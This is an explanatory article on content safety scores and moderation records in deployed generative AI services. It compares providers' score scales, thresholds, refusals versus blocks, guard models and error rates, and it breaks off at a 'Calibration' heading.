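# Content safety scores and moderation-action tracking in deployed generative AI systems

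## How a deployed AI system checks what it reads and writes

A generative AI system produces text, images or other content in response to a request. Companies that offer these systems to the public usually add separate software that checks requests and answers for harmful material. The software gives each message a content safety score, which is a number or level for one kind of harm, such as hate or self-harm. The company acts on some of those scores, perhaps by withholding an answer or closing an account, and records what it did. Over months, it can use these records to calculate counts and rates, which it may offer as evidence of how safe its service is.

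Most of the vocabulary comes up when a system handles a single message. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot, "How do people shoplift without setting off the alarm?" The user may manage a shop or be planning to steal from one.

### From the message to the record

An input check scores the question against a list of harm categories, the classes of content that a written policy restricts. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, offers developers a moderation service with thirteen categories. One is "illicit", which covers advice or instruction on committing illicit acts, and OpenAI gives "how to shoplift" as an example. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the filter on Azure OpenAI, the cloud service through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. That filter grades messages for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and has further detectors for such things as copied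 text and attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. It has no category for theft, so our shoplifting question would probably score low in every category, whatever the writer did with the answer.

A classifier, a model that assigns content to categories, does the sorting. It returns a score for each category, which is a number from 0 to 1 at OpenAI and one of four levels from "safe" to "high" at Microsoft. Somebody must then choose a threshold, the score at which the system acts. If the question got a hypothetical score of 0.62 for "illicit", a system with a threshold of 0.5 would act on it, and one with a threshold of 0.7 would let it through. OpenAI also returns a yes-or-no flag, but developers who want a different threshold can apply their own to the raw scores.

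Either threshold will produce mistakes. Suppose the policy forbids helping thieves but allows advice to shopkeepers, and the shop manager and the thief type the same question. Flagging the manager's harmless question would be a false positive, and missing the thief's violating one would be a false negative. If the classifier sees only those words, it gives both questions the same score, so any threshold gets one of them wrong.

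Other false positives are harder to excuse. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a thread on a Microsoft forum, a developer describes a chatbot with a French instruction to begin by asking each new user whether they preferred the formal or informal word for "you". The filter stopped the response and gave the reason as "Sexual (medium)". The example shows that a filter can give a plausible-looking label to a sentence about grammar, but one developer's report can't establish how often this happens.

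If the question passes the input check, the model writes an answer and an output check scores it. The answer needs its own check because it can be harmful when the question is not, or the reverse. OpenAI warns that a refusal can trigger the flag if it discusses the harmful subject, so a count of flagged outputs may include answers in which the model behaved as its developers intended.

Chatbots often stream their answers, showing the text as the model produces it, so users may see part of an answer before it has been fully checked. Azure sends the answer in segments and stops the stream if its filter finds content at a blocked level. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, describes classifiers that can also stop an answer partway, and it tells developers to discard any text that has already arrived. OpenAI lets developers request an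 answer and its moderation scores together, but the scores for a streamed answer arrive only after the whole text has been generated. By then, a developer who displays the text as it streams has shown the user the whole answer, though the scores can still be used in a record or a review of the account.

The operator may then take a moderation action, which is any response to a score or a report, from a warning to an account ban or a police referral. OpenAI suggests that developers filter the content, send it to a human reviewer, or intervene with the accounts that submit it, and advises them to treat scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic decisions to block. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) reports that the company's own products combine human review with classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time. The moderation model it offers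 to outside developers does not classify audio. Azure's filter blocks a message automatically once it reaches the configured level. Anthropic lets developers send a blocked request to a different Claude model, in some cases a less capable one, which may then answer the user.

The final step is the moderation record, a stored entry that links a message to its scores, the policy version, the action and any later review or reversal. Companies differ in how much of this they keep. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as a violation of its usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. For up to five years, an analyst could therefore have a score but not the text needed to check whether the classifier was right. Microsoft does not store prompts or answers for content filtering, though it monitors separately for abuse.

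A missing flag can also mean that no check took place. If Azure's filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request goes through unfiltered and returns the usual success code. Only an error message inside the response shows that the content was not filtered. OpenAI's service can return an error instead of scores. A developer who counts flags and ignores these errors will mistake an outage for a period with little harmful content.

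### Refusals and blocks

The person who asked about shoplifting may get no help because the model declines to answer or because a separate filter stops the exchange. These can look much the same on the screen, and the companies' own terms do not help distinguish them. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, for example, uses "refusal" for both. Using "refusal" only for the model's own words and "block" for the filter's intervention is clearer.

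Refusals and blocks leave different traces because they come from different programs. The model writes a refusal, such as "I can't help with that", the same way it writes any other answer, and the system that delivers it adds no special mark. A block comes from the classifier, and the service reports it in a separate field or as an error. Developers see these traces through an API, the interface their programs use to call the model. Each API response carries a status code, such as 200 for success or 400 for a request that the service rejected.

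| What happened | Anthropic's Claude API | Microsoft's Azure OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A filter stops the exchange before any answer | Status 200, stop reason "refusal", empty content | Status 400, error code "content_filter" |
| A filter stops a streamed answer partway | Status 200, stop reason "refusal", partial text | Status 200, finish reason "content_filter" |
| The model declines in its own words | Ordinary answer text | Ordinary answer text |

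The first row is the most likely to mislead, because a blocked request counts as an error at Microsoft and as a success at Anthropic. Anthropic warns developers that monitoring only error rates will miss its blocks, and in a batch job a blocked request is listed as "succeeded". Developers could also mistake an error for a block, since Anthropic's API returns a 400 error when an input fails its validation or copyright checks. Comparing the two services' error rates would therefore show very little about harmful content at either.

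Unlike refusals, Anthropic's blocks are usually labeled with a policy area, such as "cyber" for requests that could enable computer attacks or "bio" for dangerous laboratory methods. But two of the areas have little to do with harm in the ordinary sense. One covers requests that could help to develop competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict, and the other covers attempts to make a model write out its internal reasoning. A total of all blocks counts these together with requests for dangerous laboratory methods.

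Anthropic also acknowledges that benign work can trigger several of the categories. According to its price list as of September 2026, when a request is blocked before any output, Anthropic charges for it only in categories where it measures few false positives. These include "bio" but not "cyber", which suggests that the filter blocks harmless computer security work more often than harmless biology work.

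The fallback arrangement makes counting blocks even harder. After a conversation moves to a second model, Anthropic's system can send later turns directly to that model for about an hour. The first model never receives those turns and so never declines them. As a result, a long conversation on a restricted subject may show only one block, at the start.

Refusals are harder to count than any of this because the operator has to find them in the text, by searching for stock phrases or running another classifier over the answers. Leaving them out makes the other figures misleading. If a new version of the model declines more harmful requests than the old one did, the output filter has less harmful text to catch, so output blocks fall even though users' requests haven't changed. Output blocks would also fall if the filter had got worse. An operator can't distinguish these cases by the number of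 blocks alone, but would have a better chance by tracking refusals as well.

### How a chatbot differs from a social platform

Social platforms moderated content long before chatbots were common, and some tools are now used for both. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, for example, can check an AI model's prompts and outputs, gaming chat rooms and social messaging platforms. However, the figures from these settings mean different things.

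A social platform moderates posts written by its users, whereas a chatbot operator's own system writes half of the conversation. Because that system writes the answers, a harmful one is the operator's own product. The operator can respond by retraining the system or giving it new instructions, which a platform cannot do with its users.

Most chatbot exchanges are also private. When someone posts a threat on a public page, some readers report it, and the platform learns part of what its classifiers missed. Nobody else reads the answer that the thief gets about alarms, and the thief has no reason to complain about it. The operator hears about false positives from annoyed customers like the French chatbot's developer, but hears much less about false negatives. Users sometimes object to an answer or post a screenshot of it, but those answers are a small and unrepresentative sample of what the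 system wrote.

### Risk, and four ways of working on it

The organisation behind the chatbot presumably wants to know how much harm its service is likely to do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary guide to such questions, the AI Risk Management Framework. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of that guide, defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how large its consequences would be.

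The 0.62 on the shoplifting question is the classifier's confidence that some text belongs in a category, which is neither the likelihood nor the consequence in NIST's definition of risk. The likelihood is that of an event, here a theft that the answer made easier, and the consequence is what the shop loses. The shop took no part in the conversation, and NIST notes that harm can fall on people who never use the system. A count of blocks doesn't measure risk either, because a thousand blocked insults count the same as a thousand blocked requests for dangerous laboratory methods.

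The figures can still be useful, since a high score may well go along with a greater chance of harm, but someone has to establish that connection. NIST says the field has no consensus on robust ways to measure AI risk, and warns that measures can oversimplify and that people can game them. It also notes that a system's developer and the organisation running it may use metrics that do not match, which is a common problem for companies whose chatbots depend on another firm's classifier.

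The framework divides risk management into four functions, described in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023). Govern covers the policies, responsibilities and habits an organisation uses to deal with risk at every stage. Map establishes what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measure analyses and monitors the risks identified in Map, using quantitative or qualitative methods. Manage directs people and money to those risks in order of priority, and includes risk treatment, the planned response to each. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the 2023 framework for public comment, called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for super intelligence. The diagram published with it has the same four functions.

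Content safety scores seem to belong under Measure, and blocks and bans under Manage, a division that the software encourages. Microsoft lists block rate, the share of messages that the system blocks, among the performance indicators that customers of its moderation service can monitor. A shop manager's question that the filter blocks by mistake counts as a block, but a thief's reworded version that gets an answer does not. What can safety scores and action counts show about an organisation's risk?

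## What a content safety score says about a message

Two companies can each give a message a safety score of 0.6 and mean different things. One may mean that the message is moderately harmful, and the other that it is 60% likely to break a rule. "Safety score" can refer to at least three quantities, so anyone using the scores as evidence about risk needs to know which quantity the scores measure.

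A severity score measures how harmful the content is. A probability score estimates how likely the content is to belong to a harm category. A match score measures how closely the content fits the written definition of that category.

Even an ordinary message can rate high on one of probability, severity and closeness of match to a definition, and low on another. Almost anyone would take "You're an idiot" as an insult, so it should get a high probability and a close match to a definition of insults, but a low severity. "I'm bringing the fireworks to the office on Monday" is almost certainly about a party. The probability that it is a bomb threat is tiny, but the severity would be very high if it were one. A classifier could assign a high probability to "That wasn't your cleverest idea" being a faint insult, even though it matches the definition only weakly.

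Probability and severity scores also need different checks. If a company says that each message in a group has an 80% probability of violating its policy, reviewers can read the messages and count how many do. The probabilities are calibrated if the share is about 80%. Reviewers can check a severity score of 0.8 only by asking whether trained people using the same written scale would choose the same grade.

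### Four providers' scales

The table shows what four large providers return for text. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to AI models through Amazon Bedrock, and Gemini is Google's family of models.

| Service | Scale | Quantity | Harm categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety | Safe, low, medium or high, based on levels 0 to 7 | Severity | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm |
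| Amazon Bedrock's guardrail checks | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1 | Match to a definition, under the name "severity" | Hate, violence, insults, sexual content, misconduct |
| Google Cloud's Gemini filters | Two scores from 0 to 1, each with four levels from negligible to high | Probability and severity | Hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content, dangerous content |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0 to 1 | Confidence that the content belongs to the category | Thirteen, including separate ones for threats, graphic violence and self-harm intent |

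Microsoft's scale comes closest to the everyday meaning of severity. The company says its levels are meant to indicate how severe the consequences of showing the content would be. Developers can get the full scale from 0 to 7 for text, or a shorter one of 0, 2, 4 and 6 that merges neighbouring levels, but only the shorter scale for images. Judging by Microsoft's examples, levels 0 and 1 are "safe", 2 and 3 are "low", 4 and 5 are "medium", and 6 and 7 are "high". Some of the grades may surprise people. A sentence defending the physical punishment of children is low, a plan to bomb a hospital is high, and advice on how to shoot a stranger without getting caught is only medium.

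Amazon introduced its scores more recently, in June 2026, with a tool that lets developers run separate checks at each step of an AI agent's work and set their own thresholds, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026). AWS's *Score definitions* explains the "severity score" as how strongly the content matches the check's definition. AWS adds that the score is a property of the content, not a measure of the model's certainty. A mild but typical insult could therefore score 1 for insults.

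AWS's *GuardrailChecksPromptAttackResultEntry*, which covers attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, however, describes higher values as indicating "greater severity". A developer who read only that description could mistake a typical attack for a grave one. The same tool returns a confidence score for personal information, which does measure the model's certainty that, say, a phone number is present. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes another Bedrock filter that sorts content by confidence. A company's records could easily contain both severity and confidence figures.

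OpenAI has changed its official description of what its moderation scores mean. An older description, which a user copied into the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, said the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". In 2024, Kivlichan wrote in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* that the new model's scores represented the probability of a policy violation more accurately than before. The current guide describes each score as the model's confidence that the input contains content in that category.

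OpenAI has no severity score, but some of its categories partly indicate severity. It has separate categories for graphic violence and for harassment that includes threats, in addition to the general violence and harassment categories. A high score for graphic violence still indicates confidence, but in the presence of a more severe kind of content.

A score of 0 from OpenAI, like a missing flag, can mean that no check took place. Seven of the thirteen categories, including hate, harassment and sexual content involving minors, work only on text. If a developer sends an image alone, OpenAI returns 0 for all seven. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user shows the results for an image that the service flagged for violence with a score of only 0.35. The hate and harassment scores are exactly 0, but those zeros don't indicate whether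 the image was hateful. OpenAI also returns a list of the input types used for each score, which a company has to keep if it wants to interpret its zeros later.

### Google's two blocking methods

Google is the only one of the four to return both probability and severity for the same harm. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* defines probability as the likelihood that a response is associated with a harm, and severity as how harmful the response might be. Google's *Safety settings* compares two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up." The first might have a higher probability of being unsafe, but many people would consider the second more severe. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* still describes ratings by both probability and severity for recent models such as Gemini 4 Argon.

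Developers who use Google Cloud's API choose a threshold level for each harm category and one of two methods. With the PROBABILITY method, the filter compares only the probability level with the threshold. With the SEVERITY method, it blocks the response if either the probability level or the severity level reaches the threshold.

If the threshold is "high", both methods block an insult with high probability and low severity, but only SEVERITY blocks a possible bomb threat with low probability and high severity. The name SEVERITY is misleading because the method also uses probability. At any threshold, it blocks everything that PROBABILITY would block and sometimes more.

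SEVERITY and PROBABILITY also differ at the strictest threshold, which blocks anything rated low or above. In one of Google's sample results, a response has a hate speech probability of 0.11, rated negligible, and a severity of 0.28, rated low. SEVERITY would block that response for hate speech, but PROBABILITY would not.

Blocking on either score makes sense for a company that would rather stop several harmless remarks about fireworks than miss a real threat. But Google's rule blocks a high-severity response whether the probability is low or high, while risk in NIST's sense is lower when a disaster is a remote chance than when it is nearly certain.

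Google's documentation is inconsistent about which method applies if the developer doesn't choose one. The guide to the filters lists SEVERITY as the default, while Google Cloud's *SafetySetting*, the technical reference for the same option, lists the probability score. The reference may be out of date, since an earlier version of the guide said that models older than Gemini 1.5 defaulted to PROBABILITY. The guide is more recent, so SEVERITY is probably the default for current models, but developers can avoid the question by naming the method in each request.

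The default threshold may matter more. From Gemini 2.5 Flash onward, the filters are off unless a developer turns them on, and while they are off, they block nothing and Google returns no scores. Later in the same guide, however, Google still lists "medium and above" as the default. The filters block on probability alone for developers who set thresholds in Google Cloud's web console instead of the API, and for those who use the Gemini Developer API, a separate route to the same models. So two teams at one company could choose the same threshold, get identical model responses and report different numbers of blocks.

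Google's level names correspond to different numbers on its probability and severity scales. In its sample results, "medium" describes both a probability of 0.72 and a severity of 0.31. Google says it rounds scores to one decimal place, although the samples show many more. A severity of 0.28, labeled low, and one of 0.31, labeled medium, would both round to 0.3. If the two samples came from the same version of the filter, a company that kept only the rounded score could not tell later which level had applied.

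### When the score and the situation disagree

One of Microsoft's examples of self-harm content is a message from someone whose friend died by suicide the month before. The writer describes self-loathing and thoughts of self-harm, and asks for advice. Microsoft rates the message level 3, or "low".

The grade makes sense under Microsoft's definition, since showing someone a request for help is unlikely to do much damage. But it doesn't measure the risk to the writer, who is the person in most danger. A company that reviewed messages in order of severity would read an abusive message telling someone to kill themselves, at level 5, before the grieving person's request for help. On the four-level scale, that request gets the same grade as a sentence about Oedipus stabbing himself in the eyes.

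Whether the low grade is a problem depends on how it is used. Azure's default filter blocks only content graded medium or high, so the message would reach the model, which could respond with support. That would be better than blocking the message. But the same grade would be a poor guide for a team deciding which users need help first.

Microsoft lists "personal experiences" of self-harm under both low and medium severity, so a slightly different account of the same distress might be graded medium and blocked. OpenAI has a category for people who say they are harming themselves or intend to. This comes closer to identifying people who need help, but it may miss those who have thoughts of self-harm without intent. Bedrock's checks and Google's configurable filters have no category for self-harm.

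The harm a message can do also depends on who reads it. Müller, who was building a transcription service for psychology and psychiatry sessions, complained on a Microsoft forum that the filter was blocking transcripts as self-harm content. Only licensed clinicians could use the service, and the patients had consented. Microsoft defines severity by the consequences of showing content, but the filter apparently did not factor in who would see these transcripts. A clinician's transcript could well be more dangerous with the self-harm passages missing.

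Content can receive a low severity score without being harmful. Microsoft's "low" grade for hate also includes content that praises or defends an identity group, and its image examples include a "No Hate Speech" movement. An operator who reported all low-grade content as mild hate speech would mislabel some campaigns against hate speech.

High probabilities can also mislead. Google's guide includes a test request for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark, with an instruction to be as mean as possible. In one sample result, the filter blocks the answer for harassment at a probability of 0.72. Google defines harassment as abusive comments that target another individual, but the requested comments target the universe.

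The category definitions help explain why a refusal can trigger OpenAI's flag. The violence category covers content that depicts violence, whatever the writer thinks of it, so a refusal that describes a violent act could fit. Refusals may also trigger the "illicit" category. If our chatbot answered the shoplifting question with "I can't explain how to shoplift", it would repeat "how to shoplift", the phrase OpenAI gives as an example for that category. A high score could then accurately reflect the wording even though the model hadn't helped anyone steal.

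### Combining scores

Developers who use several services may want a single number for each message. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail, a software library that gives different classifiers a common format, provides one in a field called "score" that runs from 0 to 1. The library divides Microsoft's 0 to 7 severity by 7, according to *Azure Content Safety* in its documentation. For OpenAI, it takes the highest of the thirteen probabilities, according to *OpenAI Moderation*.

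For Microsoft's four categories, the developer can choose between the highest severity and the average. The average can go badly wrong. Microsoft grades its example of a plan to bomb a hospital at 7 for violence. If the plan scored 0 for hate, sexual content and self-harm, the average would be:

(7 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 1.75

The library's default threshold is 2, so it would pass the plan as safe. A message rated mild (level 2) in all four categories would average exactly 2 and fail. Averaging also makes the result depend on how many categories a provider offers. Adding a fifth category unrelated to bombs would lower the plan's average to 1.4.

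The library uses the maximum by default, which would catch the bomb plan. But the maximum can give a message with one problem the same score as a message with four, and it doesn't show which category produced the score. The library also keeps the separate category scores, so a company loses this information only if it stores the combined score alone.

With probabilities, the maximum can also understate the chance that a message violates some part of the policy. Suppose a message has a 0.4 probability of violating each of three categories. The maximum is 0.4, which is correct if the three always occur together. But if they were independent, the chance of at least one violation would be:

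1 − (1 − 0.4)³ ≈ 0.78

The right answer depends on how much the categories overlap, which the scores don't show. OpenAI's categories overlap, since threatening harassment is by definition also harassment.

Combining severity with probability in one score is even worse. Suppose an insult has a probability of 0.9 and a severity of 0.2, while a possible bomb threat has a probability of 0.2 and a severity of 0.9. Both messages have an average of 0.55, a product of 0.18 and a maximum of 0.9, and any formula that treats probability and severity alike will give them the same score. A moderator would probably ignore the insult and want to read the threat at once, but couldn't tell from the combined score which was which.

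### Why 0.6 doesn't travel

These differences make comparisons between providers unreliable even when their scales look the same. On Bedrock, a score of 0.6 is the fourth of six steps in how closely a text matches a definition. At OpenAI, it is the model's confidence that the text belongs to a category. At Google, it could be a probability or a severity. Microsoft's scale has no 0.6, although any-guardrail converts its level 4 to 0.57 and level 5 to 0.71.

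Dividing by 7 puts Microsoft's levels on the same 0-to-1 range as OpenAI's scores, but any-guardrail applies different default thresholds to them. It marks a Microsoft result as unsafe from level 2, or about 0.29 on the new scale. It marks an OpenAI result as unsafe if the score exceeds 0.5 or OpenAI has already flagged the message. The grieving person's message would score 0.43 after the division and count as unsafe, though Azure's default filter would allow it. An OpenAI score of 0.43 would count as safe unless OpenAI had flagged the message. Microsoft's image classifier never returns a level above 6, so the worst possible image scores 0.86, while the worst possible text scores 1.

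Providers define their categories differently, so better arithmetic wouldn't make their scores comparable. Microsoft gives "I hate you! You are so stupid" as an example of low-grade hate. OpenAI reserves hate for attacks based on characteristics such as race or religion, and counts other abuse as harassment. Google also has a separate harassment category, and Amazon has one for insults. A company that switched from Microsoft to any of the others could see its hate figures fall without any change in what people wrote.

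Scores are difficult to compare over time, even with a single provider. OpenAI told developers in *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model* that thresholds set with one model should work very similarly with later ones. But in its current guide, OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and that policies based on the scores may need recalibration. To compare two classifiers or two versions properly, a company has to run the same messages through both and check the results against human judgements.

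### Microsoft's "low" setting

So far, "low" has described the content. Microsoft also uses the word for a setting on the filter, and there its documentation contradicts itself.

If a developer sets the severity threshold to "low", the filter flags content graded low, medium or high. If the threshold is "high", it flags only the most severe content. Low is therefore the strictest of the three settings, and Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes it that way. The threshold table for Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, correctly describes what each setting flags but reverses the labels, calling low "least restrictive" and high "most restrictive".

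Microsoft repeats the mistaken labels in its overview of the filters, and suggests "High blocking" as a possible cause when the filter stops legitimate content. It also tells developers to "start restrictive, then relax" by beginning with higher severity thresholds. According to the table's description of what gets flagged, this would start them with the loosest filter.

The confusion probably arose because the web portal labelled its settings by how much they blocked, while the documentation labelled them by the severity at which blocking began. Kumar (2025), in *Azure AI Foundry content filtering documentation does not match content filtering UI*, describes spending four hours with Microsoft's support staff because the filter was blocking content for no apparent reason. The staff recommended "high", believing it would let more through, but it blocked more, and Kumar went back to "low".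 Another user, Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, quotes a setting called "Lowest blocking" that applied only to high severity, which makes it clear that low blocking goes with a high severity threshold.

An operator might choose a "high" severity threshold because Microsoft calls it the most restrictive. The filter would then let through everything graded medium, including the message telling someone to kill themselves and the advice on shooting a stranger. The number of blocks would fall, and the operator could easily conclude from this that the service had become safer. An operator who chose "low" in order to filter less might instead block the grieving person's request for help and some of the campaigns against hate speech.

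Similar settings elsewhere don't offer much guidance, because their labels don't follow one convention. Microsoft (2024) used the name "allowedContentLevel" for the level at which content is filtered, so a developer who set it to "Low" could reasonably have expected low-severity content to pass. In Microsoft's severity limit for model output on Windows, "low" permits only levels 0 and 1, so it is stricter than the default of "medium". Amazon's confidence filter has a "strength" setting instead, and "high" blocks the most. A company that moved from Amazon to Microsoft and kept "high" as its severity threshold would go from the strictest setting to the loosest.

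Developers can test how strict the filter is. Azure can return a message's severity grade and a field that shows whether the filter blocked it. If a message graded "low" is blocked, the filter is at its strictest setting, however the portal or documentation labels that setting.

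## How scores are computed and how their errors are measured

An operator can learn which severity grades its filter blocks by sending a few test messages. To judge whether the grades are right, the operator also needs to know where the scores come from and how often they are wrong.

### From a policy to a number

Someone has to decide what counts as harmful before a classifier can look for it. Hao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models*, call this "a normative governance decision", and companies decide differently. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a family of guard models, which are language models that classify another AI system's messages as safe or unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists nine categories, including copyright violation and political misinformation. Another covers advice on stealing, so our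 shoplifting question could get a high score from Qwen3Guard and low ones from Azure's filter.

People or models then label examples according to the policy. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the company repeatedly collects de-identified messages from real use, selects the ones likely to improve its moderation model most, and has experts label them. It also adds artificial examples where needed.

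The Qwen team relied more heavily on models. It collected over 1.19 million examples, some labelled by people and some synthetic, and had several Qwen models vote on the unlabelled ones. The votes agreed well with a small set of human labels. But if all the voting models mislabel the same kind of message, Qwen3Guard will probably learn the mistake.

The team also wrote harmless examples that resembled harmful ones, such as "How to make a cake" to match "How to make a bomb", so that the classifier wouldn't treat "make" as a danger sign. Harmful answers were harder to find because finished chatbots rarely write them. The team got them from base models, which haven't had safety training, so some of these training examples may read quite differently from a deployed chatbot's harmful answers.

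Training adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that a traditional classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from the examples. If the policy allows advice to shopkeepers but the examples contain no shopkeepers, the classifier can't learn the exception.

### How a guard model produces a probability

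A guard model gives its verdict in words. It receives an instruction and a conversation, and continues the text with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". To choose that word, it first computes a raw score, z, for every word it could write. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the usual way to turn two of these raw scores into a probability:

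P(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

The exponential function, exp, makes both numbers positive, and dividing by their sum makes the two probabilities add up to 1. If z is 2 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe", the probability of "unsafe" is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Raw scores of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73, because the result depends only on the gap between them. A gap of 3 gives 0.95 and a gap of 5 gives 0.99, so fairly modest gaps produce probabilities close to 1.

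The formula ignores every other word, so the two probabilities add up to 1 even when the model gives "unclear" a higher probability than either word. The score measures how likely the model is to write one word rather than the other. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that this matches the real frequency of violations, so someone has to check separately whether 73% of messages with a score of 0.73 violate the policy.

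Some guard models choose among more than two words. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a model whose first output names a risk category and comes with a probability for each of the others. The model can then explain its verdict on request. Because the explanation is written after the verdict, a reviewer should treat it as a justification rather than a record of how the model reached its decision.

### Precision, recall and rare violations

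To measure a classifier's errors, an operator needs a sample of messages with trusted labels. Three rates describe how the classifier did:

- **Recall** is the share of violating messages that it flagged.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of harmless messages that it flagged.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged messages that really violate the policy.

Recall depends only on the violating messages, and the false-positive rate depends only on the harmless ones. Precision depends on both, so it changes with how common violations are.

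Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million messages, of which 0.1% violate the policy. The classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 9,890,100 | 9,990,000 |
| All messages | 108,900 | 9,891,100 | 10,000,000 |

Of the 108,900 messages flagged, 9,000 are actual violations, so precision is about 8% and roughly eleven of every twelve flags are wrong. The classifier wrongly flags only 1% of harmless messages, but there are 999 harmless messages for every violating one.

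The number of flags is also a poor measure of changes in harm. If violations doubled to 20,000, the classifier would flag 117,800 messages, an increase of only 8%, which an operator could easily mistake for an ordinary rise in traffic.

Published tests usually report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The classifier in the example has an F1 of about 15%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, it would have a precision of 99% and an F1 of 94% on a test set in which half the messages violate the policy. A high published F1 is therefore weak evidence that most flags will be correct in a service where violations are rare.

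Small tests also leave a filter's error rate uncertain. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for Azure AI Content Safety gives no general accuracy figure because performance depends on the customer's use and data. It tells customers to measure their own error rates and suggests starting with 50 examples per category, though it says evaluation will probably take several rounds. If a filter flagged none of 50 harmless messages, its true false-positive rate could still be nearly 6%, which would mean almost 600,000 false flags in our example.

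### Fixed categories or a written policy

OpenAI's moderation model is a fixed-category classifier. For each category, OpenAI reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The figure is 0.950 for sexual content, 0.747 for illicit advice and 0.637 for threatening harassment. Because these figures differ so much, an operator that used the same threshold for every category could get a very different mix of errors in each. OpenAI published the figures in June 2026, but the tests date from the model's release in September 2024.

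An operator that wants a different policy has to label new examples and retrain a classifier of this kind, or switch to a guard model that takes the policy as input each time it runs. OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. The developer supplies a policy along with the content, and can change the policy's wording without retraining the model. The model generates written reasoning before its verdict. A shop's policy could allow advice on preventing theft and forbid advice on stealing, but the model still couldn't determine whether a manager or a thief had typed the question.

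OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) reports that the larger model had an accuracy of 46.3% on an internal test with several policies at once, compared with 43.2% for the reasoning version of GPT-5 and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. The scores are low partly because one wrong label makes the whole answer wrong. For example, with five policies and independent errors, a model that was right about each policy 86% of the time would score about 47%.

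OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Reasoning also takes time and computing power. According to *LPG* (2026), guard models that write out their reasoning ran more than ten times slower than the alternatives. OpenAI says that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some of its launches.

To run the slower Safety Reasoner on fewer messages, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers in areas such as biology and self-harm, and passes on the messages they flag. In our example, Safety Reasoner would process 108,900 messages instead of 10 million. It could remove many of the false positives, but it would not receive the 1,000 violations that the first classifier missed.

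Qwen3Guard offers less flexibility. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", it has a "controversial" label for content that some operators would allow and others wouldn't. Operators can treat controversial messages as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

The Qwen team reports an average F1 of 90.0% for its largest model on seven English tests of user prompts, but this uses whichever mode, strict or loose, scored higher on each test. An operator has to choose a mode without knowing the right answers. Strict mode alone averages about 86.2% and loose mode about 86.3%, both slightly below the 87.0% of PolyGuard, an older competitor.

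The two modes differ much more on individual tests. On Aegis, the largest model gets 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. On ToxicChat, a collection of questions to an open-source chatbot, it gets 68.9% in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode. The Qwen team attributes this to the tests' creators following different policies. OpenAI's two gpt-oss-safeguard models got 79.3% and 79.9% on ToxicChat with a short policy that OpenAI wrote for the purpose.

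*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report by the start-up Astroware AI, gives an average F1 of 92.0% for the larger of its two models on the same seven collections. HaloGuard checks only what users write, so an operator would need another classifier to check the AI system's answers.

### Scoring an unfinished answer

A streaming guard scores an answer while the chatbot is still writing it. Qwen3Guard's streaming version classifies the text after each token, which is a word or part of a word. To train it, the Qwen team had to find the token at which each harmful answer became harmful, so it cut answers off at different points and had other models write several endings for each fragment. The team marked a token as the start of the harm if at least 85% of the endings for the fragment ending there were unsafe or controversial and a separate model also judged the fragment itself unsafe.

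Because a single token is weak evidence, the streaming version flags an answer only after two suspicious tokens in a row. On English answers, the largest streaming model has an average F1 of 81.1%, compared with 83.9% for the version that reads the whole answer. In a test on 813 answers, the first sentence the streaming version flagged was the same one human annotators had flagged first about 86% of the time. The lower F1 may be worth accepting if users would otherwise see a complete harmful answer before it is checked.

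*SentGuard* (2026) checks each sentence as the chatbot finishes it and releases only those that pass. It checks whole sentences because token-by-token checks can produce unstable decisions and frequent false positives.

StreamGuard, described in *Predict, Don't React* (2026), predicts how harmful the rest of an answer is likely to be. It can stop the answer before anything harmful appears, but its score is harder to check because a reviewer may later find only a harmless half-sentence in the record and have no way of knowing what would have followed.

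### Calibration

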